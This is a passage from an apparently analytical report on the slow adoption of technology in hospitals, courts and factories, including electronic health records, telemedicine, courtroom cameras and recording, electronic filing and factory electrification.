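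Medicare's first payment rule, from about 1999, did little to change this. *The Role of Telehealth in an Evolving Health Care Environment* (Institute of Medicine, 2012) explains that the rule required a clinician at each end of the link and split one fee between them. From 2001 the distant doctor received the full fee and the patient's clinic about $25, but only if the clinic was in a rural area.

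Licensing made it hard for doctors to practice across state lines. A doctor who regularly treated patients in another state might need a license there, and South Carolina, for example, asked applicants for two photographs, a personal appearance and, if possible, the signatures of three local doctors. But licensing cannot explain why the first television links closed, because the one between Omaha and Norfolk was within Nebraska and the one in Boston was within the city.

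Sending X-rays and other images to a distant radiologist was one form of telemedicine that did spread. Radiologists already read films that arrived by mail or courier, their equipment was becoming digital anyway, and Medicare paid for remote readings because radiologists did not normally meet the patient. Because radiology had all three advantages, its success does not show whether inertia, missing complements or regulation was the main obstacle to other forms of telemedicine.

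The hospitals of the Department of Veterans Affairs provide a better test of the payment rule, because they pay doctors salaries and do not depend on a fee for each consultation. *Telehealth services and the Medicare program* (2016), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that 736,000 veterans used telehealth in 2015, about one in eight of the system's patients. In 2014 about 68,000 people used it under Medicare's ordinary fee rules, fewer than one in 500 of those covered. The veterans' figure includes more kinds of service, such as monitoring patients at home, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Video was also cheap by then. In the 1970s, when it was expensive, a salaried system would have had much less reason to buy it.

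### The first computer records

An electronic health record is a patient record that a hospital or doctor keeps on a computer. El Camino Hospital, a community hospital in Mountain View, California, began installing one of the first hospital-wide systems in December 1971 and had converted nearly every department nine months later. *A Large-Scale Professionally Oriented Medical Information System Five Years Later* (Watson, 1977), written by a doctor on its staff, describes how doctors and nurses used a light pen to choose words on a screen when they ordered drugs and tests or looked up results. New doctors got an hour of training and were offered a second.

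Doctors personally entered 75 percent of orders, not counting those they telephoned in. The share was 90 percent in obstetrics and gynecology but only 30 percent in the medical services. In a secret ballot in August 1974, 94 percent of the nurses and a majority of the roughly 300 doctors voted to keep the system.

Watson's account suggests why doctors liked the computer system. Laboratory results appeared on every screen as soon as the laboratory entered them, and X-ray reports arrived an average of 11 hours sooner than on paper. Doctors had stored more than 650 of their own standard sets of orders. If the computer rejected an order, the doctor could override it and leave a nurse to interpret the instruction. Watson thought this a great psychological advantage because the doctor, not the machine, made the final decision. Teachers similarly asked whether a classroom machine saved effort and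 whether it weakened their authority.

In the system's early days, the doctors seriously considered stopping the entry of laboratory results, and Watson believed that they would eventually have given up the whole system if they had. Doctors continued to write or dictate their notes because the hospital did not think computerizing them was worth the cost. Watson was an enthusiast, but evaluators working under a federal contract also reported better care and savings greater than the system's cost. Plotnick (2010), in *Computers, Systems Theory, and the Making of a Wired Hospital*, treats the case as evidence that systems engineering could succeed in health care, which many people had thought too complex for it.

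Few hospitals adopted computer information systems quickly. *Policy Implications of Medical Information Systems* (1977), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described the existing systems as mostly prototypes. A hospital system cost between $4 and $9 per patient per day to run, some doctors resisted changing how they recorded information, and developers had not yet made most systems adaptable to other institutions.

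In 1996, more than twenty years after doctors at El Camino began entering orders by computer, fewer than 1 percent of hospitals had doctors doing the same. By 2009 that share had risen to 24 percent, while the share with a basic database of clinical information had risen from 13 to 81 percent. These figures come from a large commercial survey of hospitals used in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012).

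On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, both technologies were growing at similar rates, about 0.25 a year for the database and 0.29 for doctors' order entry. At those rates, going from 10 to 90 percent takes 15 to 17 years, about twice as long as desktop computers took in schools. The two hospital technologies differed mainly in when they started to spread. An observer of doctors' order entry between 1975 and 1995 could have concluded that hospitals did not want it.

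### How many hospitals had electronic records in 2008

Ashish Jha and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that only about 9 percent of American hospitals surveyed in 2008 had even a "basic" electronic record. Among hospitals without one, 74 percent cited a lack of capital as a barrier, 44 percent the cost of maintenance, 36 percent resistance from doctors and 30 percent a shortage of staff with computing skills. Like the Ohio principals who blamed missing radios, hospital managers may have found it easier to blame a lack of money than to admit a quarrel with their own staff.

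Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, reanalyzed the same survey and showed how much the 9 percent figure depended on its definition. To count as having a basic record, a hospital needed all ten functions on a list in at least one clinical unit, so a hospital with nine counted the same as one with none. The median hospital had six, and the most common number was eight. Officials and newspapers had repeated the figure as if the other 91 percent of hospitals worked entirely on paper. In another survey from the same year as the first, 73 percent of hospitals said they had at least partly installed an electronic record, though only 17 percent said they had finished.

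Everson and colleagues also estimated that, allowing for errors in answering the survey, as many as 30 percent of hospitals might have had a basic record. This estimate is generous, because more than half of the 885 hospitals it includes did not report that doctors ordered drugs by computer, and many had no computerized doctors' notes. Across all hospitals, 84 percent had computerized patients' personal details, but only 27 percent had computerized doctors' notes. Hospitals had by then put most of the information that clerks and laboratories produced onto computers, but had made much less progress with functions that required doctors to work differently. It is fair to say that hospitals were well over halfway to having access to computerized records in 2008, but the 9 percent figure is closer to a measure of changed practice.

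### The forecast of $81 billion a year

In 2005 Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND predicted that electronic records could save the United States up to $81 billion a year. Dranove and colleagues explain that the RAND team extrapolated from earlier studies to a country in which 90 percent of hospitals and doctors had such records. The team expected savings to begin at about $42 billion a year and reach $77 billion after fifteen years, with several million fewer harmful drug reactions each year. Companies that stood to gain from the sale of record systems, including Cerner and General Electric, helped pay for the work.

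Jaan Sidorov, a medical director at a health plan that had adopted electronic records early, replied in 2006 that the forecast's assumptions were unrealistic. The forecast appeared to assume that the software would replace a doctor's clerks, but Sidorov argued that in practice doctors gave the clerks other work. It also assumed fewer duplicate tests, but a record that makes tests easier to order and justify could just as well lead to more testing.

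The underlying studies were also a weak basis for a national forecast. In the same year Basit Chaudhry and colleagues reviewed 257 studies of health information technology. Eight of the ten that looked at the use of services found significant reductions of 8.5 to 24 percent, mainly in laboratory tests and X-rays. None of the ten reliably estimated the money saved. About a quarter of the 257 studies came from four institutions that had built their own systems over many years. Their results were a poor guide to what would happen when an ordinary hospital bought software from a vendor.

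RAND returned to the question in 2013, when Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones acknowledged in *Health Affairs* that the savings had not appeared and that annual health spending had risen by about $800 billion since 2005. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and hospitals and doctors who had not reorganized care around the new records. They still thought the original promise could be met if those things changed. That defense is hard to test, since any shortfall can be blamed on organizations not having changed enough. It would be more convincing if hospitals that had made those changes did save money.

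### Where records saved money

Dranove and colleagues tested almost exactly this by combining records of software adoption with the costs that hospitals reported to Medicare between 1996 and 2009. Their data covered 4,231 hospitals, of which about 2,200 had usable information on basic systems and 3,300 on advanced ones. Basic systems stored clinical data, offered advice on decisions or handled orders electronically, while with advanced ones, doctors entered orders or notes themselves.

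They measured a missing complement by location. A county counted as IT-intensive if it was in the top quarter for the share of its firms in industries that make or heavily use information technology, and 42 percent of the hospitals were in such counties. Leaving out the control variables, they estimated:

log(cost per admission) = a·E + b·L + c·(E × IT) + d·(L × IT) + hospital effect + year effect

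Here E is 1 if the hospital adopted its system within the past three years, L is 1 if it adopted at least three years ago, and IT is 1 in an IT-intensive county. The hospital effect (called a fixed effect) accounts for hospital traits that stay constant, such as an expensive location, so the estimate compares each hospital with itself before adoption. The year effect removes cost changes common to all hospitals. The long-run effect of adoption is b + d in IT-intensive counties and b in other counties.

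On average, electronic records did not reduce costs and in many of the estimates raised them by 1 or 2 percent. The average concealed a large difference between places:

| Change in cost per admission, three years or more after adoption | IT-intensive counties | Other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 3.4 percent lower | 1.3 percent higher (not statistically significant) |
| Advanced system | 2.2 percent lower (marginally significant) | 3.8 percent higher |

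A saving of 3.4 percent was worth about $2 million a year to the average hospital in the data, which had annual costs of about $61 million. Installing a system cost a typical city hospital between $3 million and $9 million. If every American hospital had saved 3.4 percent in 2009, when the country spent roughly $760 billion on hospital care, the total would have been about $26 billion, a third of RAND's figure. RAND's forecast also covered doctors' offices, but even the successful hospitals' savings fell far short of the scale it described.

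Skills inside the hospital also mattered, but for a shorter time than location did. Dranove and colleagues measured a hospital's experience by the number of programmers and software applications it had in 1996. Hospitals with more experience had noticeably lower costs in the first three years after adopting an advanced system. After that the others had caught up, perhaps because they could hire the people they needed. Hiring is easier where such people live, which may be why the effect of location lasted. The savings were concentrated in counties where other hospitals employed many programmers. A large number of programmers in other industries made no difference, so the scarce skill seems to have been knowledge of hospital computing.

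This is good evidence for missing complements, though nobody assigned the systems at random. Hospitals in IT-intensive counties may have adopted them because they expected savings for some other reason, but costs in the two groups of counties followed similar paths before adoption, which counts against that explanation. Dranove and colleagues also tried to isolate adoption unrelated to expected costs, using each hospital's distance from software vendors and the choices of related hospitals elsewhere. These estimates had the same direction but were imprecise. The cost data leave out most doctors' pay, so a system that moved work from clerks to doctors could look cheaper than it was. The data also don't measure patients' health, on which most studies had found small benefits.

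### Co-invention in practice

After buying the software, hospitals still had to fit it to their doctors' work. At one large teaching hospital, the computing staff set up the records for doctors treating severe injuries and illnesses at the main site. Doctors at the smaller branches had to click through many screens to deal with routine complaints, often while the patient waited. Nobody had the job of updating a record after an emergency, so the branch doctors did that too, and their days grew longer. Fixing this meant redesigning the screens for each kind of user and deciding who would keep the records current. At another hospital, eye doctors who had always drawn what they saw could not find a place for their drawings in the new format.

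Managers can't plan all of this co-invention, because many problems appear only when people use the system. Each hospital also faces somewhat different problems, so experience nearby is very useful. Dranove and colleagues point out that El Camino, a small hospital that would normally have been slow to adopt, could draw on the skilled people around Silicon Valley. Its supplier, Technicon, was also in Mountain View. Hospitals around Milwaukee, which is not known for its computer industry, did better than expected with advanced records because Epic, their vendor, was less than ninety minutes away.

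### England's national program

England tried to save hospitals this trouble by buying computer systems for all of them at once. In 2002 the government began the National Programme for IT, which was to give every patient an electronic record by 2010. A central agency signed contracts worth about £6 billion with a handful of large companies, each responsible for one or two regions. Hospitals were not parties to the contracts, so they had little power to make a supplier adapt the software to their needs.

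Accenture gave up its two regions in 2006, and the health service ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008. In 2011 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending, concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on detailed care records had not been value for money. The government announced that it would dismantle the program. That year Aziz Sheikh and colleagues, who had followed 12 of the first hospitals to install the systems, reported in the *BMJ* that hospitals needed more say in choosing and adapting the systems.

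Other parts of the program succeeded. By the end of 2007 every acute hospital in England could store and view X-rays digitally. Radiology departments already worked with a standard product, the image, and digital storage replaced film without requiring ward doctors to reorganize their work. English family doctors had also moved to computer records well before the program began, using systems they chose themselves, with the government paying part of the cost. Both comparisons support co-invention as the explanation for the failure in hospitals, but some of the hospital software was also unfinished by the promised delivery date, which can make a program fail however well it consults its users.

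### What records changed for doctors

Computer records first made information easier for doctors to find, but later systems also made doctors responsible for entering more of it. Medicare's cost data could not show this work, but observers could time it. In a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, observers followed 57 American doctors in their offices and found that they spent 27 percent of the working day face to face with patients and 49 percent on records and desk work. A study cited by Dranove and colleagues found that electronic records were associated with 15 to 26 percent more nursing hours per patient day in California hospitals between 1998 and 2007. Vendors now sell AI that writes doctors' notes, largely to reduce this paperwork.

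Computer records did change medical practice, starting with the paperwork. Doctors still saw one patient at a time, and hospitals kept their departments and hierarchies. By 2009 the government had decided to pay hospitals and doctors to adopt computer records, partly because the market had been so slow to do so.

The causes of that slowness are hard to separate using the histories of individual hospitals. El Camino had a supplier in the same town, a federal contract, a vote for its staff and no trainee doctors to retrain each year, and we cannot tell from one hospital which of these it needed. The television links lost their grants when transmission was expensive, Medicare would not pay and the telephone was often good enough. If any one of those obstacles had disappeared in 1975, the others might still have closed the clinic at Logan Airport.

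## Cameras, videotape, sound recording and electronic filing in courts

Courts make many of their own rules, so they could forbid machines that a school would have left unused. American courts kept cameras out for decades, and California barred sound recordings as the official record in most important civil cases. Some of these rules protect due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. Others protect the work and income of lawyers or court reporters, who usually defend them as fair too. Two ways to tell these rules apart are to compare the objections with test results and to look at what courts did after a ban ended.

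### Broadcasting trials

In early 1935 a New Jersey court tried Bruno Hauptmann for the murder of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son. Hundreds of reporters and photographers crowded into the small town of Flemington. The judge forbade photography while the court was sitting, but newsreel companies filmed some of the testimony anyway, and cinemas showed it. In 1937 the American Bar Association adopted Canon 35, which told judges not to allow photographs or broadcasts, on the grounds that they lowered the dignity of the court and misled the public. The association extended the ban to television in 1952. The canon had no legal force by itself, but most states adopted its substance.

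Fairness to the defendant later became the main argument, through the case of the Texas financier Billie Sol Estes. Short, Florence and Marsh (1975) recount in *An Assessment of Videotape in the Criminal Courts* that at least 12 cameramen attended his pretrial hearings, which went out live on radio and television. By the time the trial began, the broadcasters had a booth in the courtroom, and the judge let them videotape the whole trial without sound. In 1965 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, finding that television had made the proceedings inherently unfair.

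Short and colleagues describe this case and a 1963 ruling about a man called Rideau as examples of the abuses that led courts to ban cameras. But Canon 35 was already more than 25 years old in 1963, and Rideau's case did not involve cameras in court. A film crew had recorded his confession in jail, and a local television station had shown it before the trial.

In 1977 Florida began an experiment that allowed cameras in its courts without the defendant's consent. A jury convicted two Miami Beach police officers of burglary, and they appealed because television had shown almost three minutes of their trial, all of it from the prosecution's side. In *Chandler v. Florida* (1981) the Supreme Court upheld the convictions without dissent, noting that nobody had produced data showing that the mere presence of broadcasters harmed a trial. Florida allowed one television camera with one operator and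 no extra lights, and the judge could turn the camera away to protect a witness. Much of the disruption in the Estes case had come from bulky equipment and the many people running it, so better cameras had removed part of the objection. Every state now allows cameras in at least some of its courts.

Federal trial courts still forbid broadcasting. A rule of criminal procedure has banned it since 1946, and the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, extended that policy to television in 1962 (Ebersole, *The Potential for Video Technology in the Courts*, 1972). Ebersole, who worked for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, was sure in 1972 that trials would be on television within the decade. This happened in Florida and a few other states.

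From 1991 to 1994, six federal trial courts and two appeals courts allowed cameras in civil cases. Most participating judges saw little or no effect on the people in court, and they viewed cameras more favorably afterwards. The Federal Judicial Center's researchers recommended allowing cameras. The Judicial Conference refused because it feared that cameras would intimidate some witnesses and jurors. It kept the ban after a second experiment between 2011 and 2015.

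Due process can't be the whole reason federal courts generally keep cameras out of trials, since state courts must respect the same constitutional right and many of them televise trials. Broadcasting benefits the public and the broadcasters, while the judges who decide the policy mostly see risks. That may be enough to preserve the old rule even without an organized lobby. A few federal appeals courts, which have no witnesses or jurors to intimidate, allow video of lawyers' arguments.

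In June 2026 two bills to put cameras in federal courtrooms advanced in Congress with bipartisan support. The Judicial Conference still opposes them. According to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*, it now also cites the danger of deepfakes, realistic false recordings made with AI. Senator Dick Durbin, who supports the change, argues that Americans should be able to see arguments and decisions that will affect them for generations (Funk 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Cameras at Supreme Court*). The deepfake objection may have merit, but the Conference opposed cameras long before raising it.

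### Trials on videotape

A few judges wanted to use television for the trial itself. In November 1971 Judge James McCrystal of Erie County, Ohio, held the first American trial in which the jury saw all the testimony on videotape. The National Center for State Courts, a research organization, described how the method worked in a 1990 report, reprinted in its *Prerecorded Videotaped Trials* (2022).

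The judge picked simple civil cases, many of them about minor car accidents, and gave the lawyers about six months to record their witnesses. The lawyers chose the time and place and questioned the witnesses without a judge in the room. When a lawyer objected to a question, a technician noted the time shown on the tape. The judge later watched only the few minutes around each objection and ruled on it, which usually took less than an hour per case. If the parties still had not settled, a jury watched the tapes while a court official blanked out the picture and sound of anything the judge had excluded. Meanwhile, the judge could try another case across the hall.

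By 1990 Ohio had held more than 200 of these jury trials, or at least 250 by McCrystal's own count. About a third of Erie County's civil cases went onto the videotape list, and they finished 10 to 12 months earlier than cases tried in the ordinary way. Presenting the evidence took about a day and a half, compared with almost two and a half days in other civil trials. When another Ohio county had a backlog of disputes over land taken for public use, McCrystal presided over 27 cases in 21 days using two courtrooms.

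The comparison of trial times exaggerates the benefit because the judge chose cases that would have been quick anyway. The method suited claims of under $100,000 with two lawyers and no more than six witnesses. The NCSC report itself suggests that the choice of cases could explain the shorter trials.

Researchers in the 1970s studied whether videotape changed what juries decided. The Battelle Memorial Institute surveyed more than 500 jurors who had decided videotaped cases, and over 60 percent preferred a recorded trial to a live one. A four-year research program at Michigan State University found that videotape had no significant effect on verdicts or on how jurors judged testimony. A separate 1978 study by Barbara Lane Hart found no effect on what jurors remembered. Such experiments can miss small effects, but they were much better evidence than a trial lawyer's impression of what sways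 a jury.

Many lawyers nevertheless disliked videotaped trials. For *Opening Pandora's Box*, Grow and Johnson (1975) sent questionnaires to all 630 federal trial and appeals judges and to 1,600 trial lawyers. Only 498 people replied, about 22 percent, but a telephone check of nonrespondents found similar opinions. Both judges and lawyers liked recording testimony at a time that suited the witnesses and keeping inadmissible evidence from the jury. They disliked the judge's absence while the lawyers questioned the witnesses and while the jury watched.

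Judges and lawyers in the survey also ranked lower costs for the parties as the most important saving and, taken together, ranked lower costs for the state last. Grow and Johnson concluded that the legal profession would reject videotape if it made lawsuits more expensive for the parties, however much time it saved the courts. Ohio's rules risked doing this, because lawyers and their clients paid $20 to $40 an hour for the recording, while most of the savings in judges' and jurors' time went to the court. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had described this mismatch of costs and benefits. In Erie County the local bar association solved the problem by buying most of the equipment and paying the technician.

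Few other Ohio courts followed, even though the law allowed them to. From 1972 the state's rules permitted videotape for all the evidence in a civil trial, and judges could order it over the lawyers' objections, which judges in other states could not do. The NCSC report calls local attorneys the largest obstacle. They argued that cross-examination worked better in front of a jury and that a trial without a judge in the room was not a real trial. One lawyer also said it was useful to see a hostile witness "squirm".

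These arguments mix due process with professional interest, since a lawyer who is good at live cross-examination has a skill to protect. Habit also played a part. Erie County lawyers first had to work with a judge who could insist on videotape. After almost twenty years, those whom the NCSC's staff interviewed supported the system, and lawyers themselves requested a quarter of the cases on the videotape list.

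Court reporters objected as well. *Video Technology in the Courts* (Coleman, 1977) quotes a former president of the National Shorthand Reporters Association, who complained that supporters counted the time saved for judges and juries but not the time lawyers and witnesses spent making tapes. He also warned of delays when appeals judges had to watch a trial instead of reading the transcript. He had an obvious interest, but Ebersole, who had none and was hopeful about video, agreed with him about appeals. Ebersole argued that few lawyers would sit through a tape when they could read a transcript in a fraction of the time.

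Videotape did spread for depositions, the sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. When a witness could not come to court, someone used to read the deposition aloud to the jury. A tape of the witness speaking was plainly better, and nobody's job had to change.

### Bail hearings by television

Live television links seemed just as harmless. In 1972 a Chicago court held the first bail hearings by video telephone, with the defendants at a police station two and a half miles away, and in 1974 Philadelphia began using closed-circuit television for the same purpose. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial and how much money the defendant must put up as security. Holding the hearing by television avoids moving prisoners.

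Cook County, which includes Chicago, moved most of its bail hearings for serious crimes to closed-circuit television in 1999, with the defendant appearing on a screen from another room. Hearings for a few of the gravest crimes, including murder, remained live. Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues examined about 645,000 cases from 1991 to 2007 for the *Journal of Criminal Law and Criminology* (2010). After the change, average bail rose by 51 percent for the crimes that had moved to television but did not rise significantly for the others. The county went back to live hearings at the end of 2008, while facing a lawsuit over the televised ones.

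This is strong evidence that the new procedure raised bail, because any general trend toward severity should have affected the live hearings too. It does not show why. Defendants may have looked worse on screen, or they may have been hurt by being in a different room from their lawyers, who could not whisper a question to them. Nobody in court could have noticed the effect from individual hearings, and finding it took many thousands of records. The higher bail presumably kept more people in jail while they waited for trial.

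The juror experiments had found video harmless, but they tested recorded testimony in longer trials, where jurors had time to discuss it, and not short hearings in which a judge decided whether someone went home. When courts moved hearings online during the pandemic, the Cook County study was one of the few large studies of how video affects a judge's decision. Its results suggest that a court is sometimes right to wait for evidence even when a technology works well and saves money.

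### The 1983 test of sound recording

Courts also had to choose how to record their proceedings. A court reporter takes down every word on a shorthand machine and types a transcript if somebody orders one. Appeals judges rely on this record to decide whether the trial judge made a mistake. Federal reporters earn a government salary plus transcript fees from the parties, and tape recorders threatened both.

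Federal law at first allowed trial courts to record proceedings only by "shorthand or mechanical means." In 1982, after Congress's auditors had argued for sound recording, Congress told the Judicial Conference to test it. *A Comparative Evaluation of Stenographic and Audiotape Methods* (Greenwood, Horney and colleagues, 1983) describes the experiment, which the Federal Judicial Center ran in 12 courtrooms across 10 regional circuits. Court reporters kept making the official record while employees of the clerk's office ran tape recorders and logged who was speaking. When someone ordered a transcript from the reporter, the Center had a typing company produce a second one from the tapes.

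The researchers sampled 2,483 pages from 82 cases and compared the two versions. In a subsample of 680 pages, they tried to settle every difference by listening to the tape. Leaving aside matters of style, they found 5,717 differences, about eight to a page. The typists working from tape were right in 56 percent and the reporters in 36 percent. In 3 percent both were wrong, and the tape could not settle the rest. When the reporters were given the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, the typists were right in 58 percent and the reporters in 42 percent.

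Most of these differences were trivial. For the full sample, panels of judges and lawyers picked out 744 that were likely to matter at a trial or on appeal. The transcript typed from tape was right in 62 percent of them, even when the researchers counted every unclear case in the reporters' favor. The typists made an important error about every nine pages, and the reporters made one about every five or six. The true rates are higher, because the comparison could not detect mistakes that appeared in both transcripts.

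Recording did well on speed and cost too:

| | Sound recording | Court reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcripts delivered within 30 days | 83 percent | 64 percent |
| Ordinary transcripts delivered within 35 days | 100 percent | 77 percent |
| Average yearly cost to the government | $18,604 | $40,514 |
| Projected cost over six years | about $125,000 | about $275,000 |

The delivery figures may be unfair to the reporters, who might have given transcripts to the parties before filing them with the court. Two operators reported serious equipment breakdowns over 4,200 hours of recording. One lost half a day, and the other had trouble on five days. The Center had not bought backup machines for the experiment, although it included them in its cost estimate.

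The accuracy test used the tape as its standard, which favored the people typing from it. If a microphone missed a remark that the reporter heard, the test could have counted the reporter's correct version as a mistake. Crediting the reporters with every unintelligible passage makes up for some of this, but not for words the tape didn't pick up at all.

The reporters' two national associations hired a consulting firm, Resource Planning Corporation, to analyze the study. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Court Reporters and Electronic Recording* (1984) reprints the firm's critique alongside the Center's reply. Before the experiment began, the Center had sent its plan to more than 90 parties for comment, including a task force of reporters, and the two sides had disagreed seriously about how to do the research. Reporters' jobs were at stake, so their criticisms should be checked, but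 not ignored. The Center also had an interest in the result, since it belonged to the courts that would save the money. But even if the critics had shown that the two methods were equally accurate, recording would still have cost less than half as much.

The Judicial Conference allowed sound recording from 1984 and let each judge choose between it and a reporter. Recording became usual in bankruptcy courts and before magistrate judges, who handle preliminary and lesser matters, while most federal trial judges kept their reporters. Permission was not enough to make judges switch if they had reporters and liked them. A trial judge who switches to tape loses a skilled assistant who can read back an answer on request, and the $22,000 saved does not go to the judge. Reporters also improved their service, and many can now put a live transcript on the judge's screen.

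Alaska set up its court system when it became a state in 1959, so it had no such arrangement to disturb. Few shorthand reporters were available, and its courts have relied on sound recording from the beginning.

### California's ban on recording

California's legislature first authorized courts to hire shorthand reporters in 1861. From the late 1980s the state tried recording in some of its main trial courts, and the courts' governing council later adopted rules to allow it more widely. The reporters' association sued, and in 1995 an appeals court struck down the rules because they conflicted with state law. The law in force in 2026 lets courts record small civil cases, misdemeanors and minor offenses when no reporter is available. It forbids recording for the official record in other cases, including divorce, child custody and restraining orders against violent partners.

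This mattered less while every courtroom had a reporter. Then budget cuts led many courts to stop providing reporters in civil cases, and people who wanted a record had to hire their own, which can cost thousands of dollars. In 2018 the state Supreme Court ruled that courts had to supply a reporter to anyone too poor to pay, but the courts often had none available.

Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero (2026) reports in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court* that California courts held more than a million civil, family and probate hearings in the year to March 2024 without any means of producing an official transcript. These were over 70 percent of proceedings in those categories. Los Angeles County held more than 332,000 hearings with no word-for-word record in 2023, or about 1,300 a working day. Without a record an appeal usually fails, because appeals courts presume that the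 trial judge was right. One legal charity said it had turned away dozens of victims of abuse for this reason.

Court reporters' unions opposed a bill to allow recording in all civil cases, and it failed in California's legislature in 2024. All or nearly all of Los Angeles County's courtrooms already had recording equipment. That September the county's judges issued an order allowing recording in cases that involved fundamental rights, without waiting for the legislature. Santa Clara County followed in November. In December the ACLU of Northern California (2024), a civil liberties group, pointed out that a person's chance of getting a record now depended on living in one of those two counties instead of the other 56.

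On August 10, 2026, the state Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts must record a hearing if someone who cannot afford a private reporter asks for a record and no official reporter is available. The court left in place the statute prohibiting most electronic recording but used its old common-law power to help poor litigants to read an exception into it. Courts must still use a reporter when they have one. The ruling does not settle who pays to turn the recording into a transcript for an appeal, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), a summary on an appellate law firm's blog.

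The court reporters argued that courts had caused much of the shortage themselves by managing and spending poorly. They expected the supply to grow because California now recognizes licenses from some other states and certifies voice writers, who repeat the proceedings into a speech-recognition device and need much less training. Some reporters and a family lawyer testified that microphones miss speakers, that long stretches of recordings are unintelligible, and that the staff who should be monitoring the equipment have other duties. In *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings*, a report by the San Francisco radio station KALW, the court reporter Todd Combs adds that a single wrong or missing word could decide an appeal. Unlike a tape recorder, a reporter can interrupt to ask a witness to repeat an answer.

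These are fair points about quality. They justify preferring reporters to recordings, but not banning recordings when no reporter is available. The court did not decide which method is more accurate, because it thought a recording "better than no record at all". The state also allowed recordings in misdemeanor cases, where a person can go to jail. Due process therefore explains very little of the ban, and by the end it had become an argument against the ban. Reporters did have a practical reason to defend the ban, because courts that can fill a gap with a machine have less need to raise pay and recruit.

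Across the three institutions, California's courts are the clearest case of regulation holding back a useful tool. The equipment was already in the courtrooms, other courts had used the same method for decades, and judges began using it as soon as they felt able to. By November 2026, people in certain Los Angeles cases could request an official audio record if there was no court reporter and they couldn't afford a private one (Dangelantonio, 2026, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some hearings*). The change took a lawsuit and came more than forty years after the federal experiment.

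### Electronic filing

Lawyers used to file court documents on paper, which clerks stamped, entered in a register and put in a folder. In the mid-1990s the federal trial court in northern Ohio faced thousands of asbestos claims from merchant seamen, which produced more paper than its clerks could handle. The federal courts' administrative office built a system that let lawyers file over the internet. A few other courts tried it next. The judiciary began installing it in bankruptcy courts across the country in 2001 and in general trial courts in 2002, and nearly all of these courts had it within about five years.

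Electronic filing faced few obstacles. Lawyers already wrote their documents on computers, so filing them electronically saved a trip or a courier's fee and let them work until midnight on the day of a deadline. Clerks had less paper to handle, and several people could read the same file at once. The judiciary paid most of the cost, largely from the fees it charges the public to view documents online. The users got most of the benefit and paid little of the cost, unlike the Ohio lawyers who had to pay for videotaping.

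No organized profession lost its work to electronic filing. Judges still read briefs and held hearings, and lawyers still made the same arguments in the same order, in documents that looked like the paper ones. Digital radiology images had spread through hospitals for similar reasons. Due process raised a smaller difficulty. People without lawyers might not have a computer or know how to use the system, so most courts let them continue to file on paper.

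Federal rules changed as electronic filing spread. From 1996 they let each court accept electronic filing, from 2006 they let a court require it, and since 2018 they have required it of nearly everyone with a lawyer. By 2018 most lawyers had been filing electronically for years, so the national requirement mainly affected the few still filing on paper, for whom courts would otherwise have had to run a second system.

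Central purchasing does not explain the success of electronic filing in the US federal courts, because England's health service also bought computer systems centrally and largely failed. The federal courts tried their system in a few places first, and each court then ran its own copy and wrote its own local rules. Their work was also much simpler to computerize than a hospital's. State courts, where counties often ran separate systems, generally took longer. The US Supreme Court had less to gain because it has few filings and plenty of clerks. It waited until 2017 and continued to require paper copies.

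Electronic filing became almost universal without changing how courts decide cases. Lawsuits still pass through the same stages. Federal civil cases that went to trial took longer in the early 2020s than in 2000, for reasons that have little to do with filing.

The separate local copies later became a security burden. In 2025 the judiciary disclosed that hackers had been attacking its case-management system, which then consisted of about 200 local installations, each needing its own security. In September 2026 a "state-of-the-art" revamp of federal electronic dockets was among the main topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

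## Comparison with factories, farms and telephone exchanges

Schools, hospitals and courts took decades to make much use of some machines, but so did businesses with strong reasons to cut costs. American factories needed about thirty years to replace most of their steam power with electric motors. Farmers kept horses long after they could buy tractors, and the country's largest telephone company finished replacing its switchboard operators almost ninety years after the invention of the automatic switch. Since private firms were also slow, public funding and professional control cannot fully explain the delays in the three institutions.

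### Electric motors in factories

In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that productivity was still growing slowly even though companies had bought so many computers. The economic historian Paul David argued, in *Computer and Dynamo* and a shorter 1990 article, that electricity had followed the same course. Factories began using electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s. David drew on *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) by the energy researcher Warren Devine, which describes the change to electric motors stage by stage.

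A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work then had to zigzag across the floor.

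Manufacturers first used electricity to turn their existing shafts. In the 1890s, a single basement motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafting. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the same decade some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. One department could work late while the others were idle, and a factory typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. The coal savings were a weak reason to rebuild, because fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs.

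The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. With no shafts overhead, they could install traveling cranes and skylights and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports, which often described 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers who reported their results to engineering societies were probably enthusiasts, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

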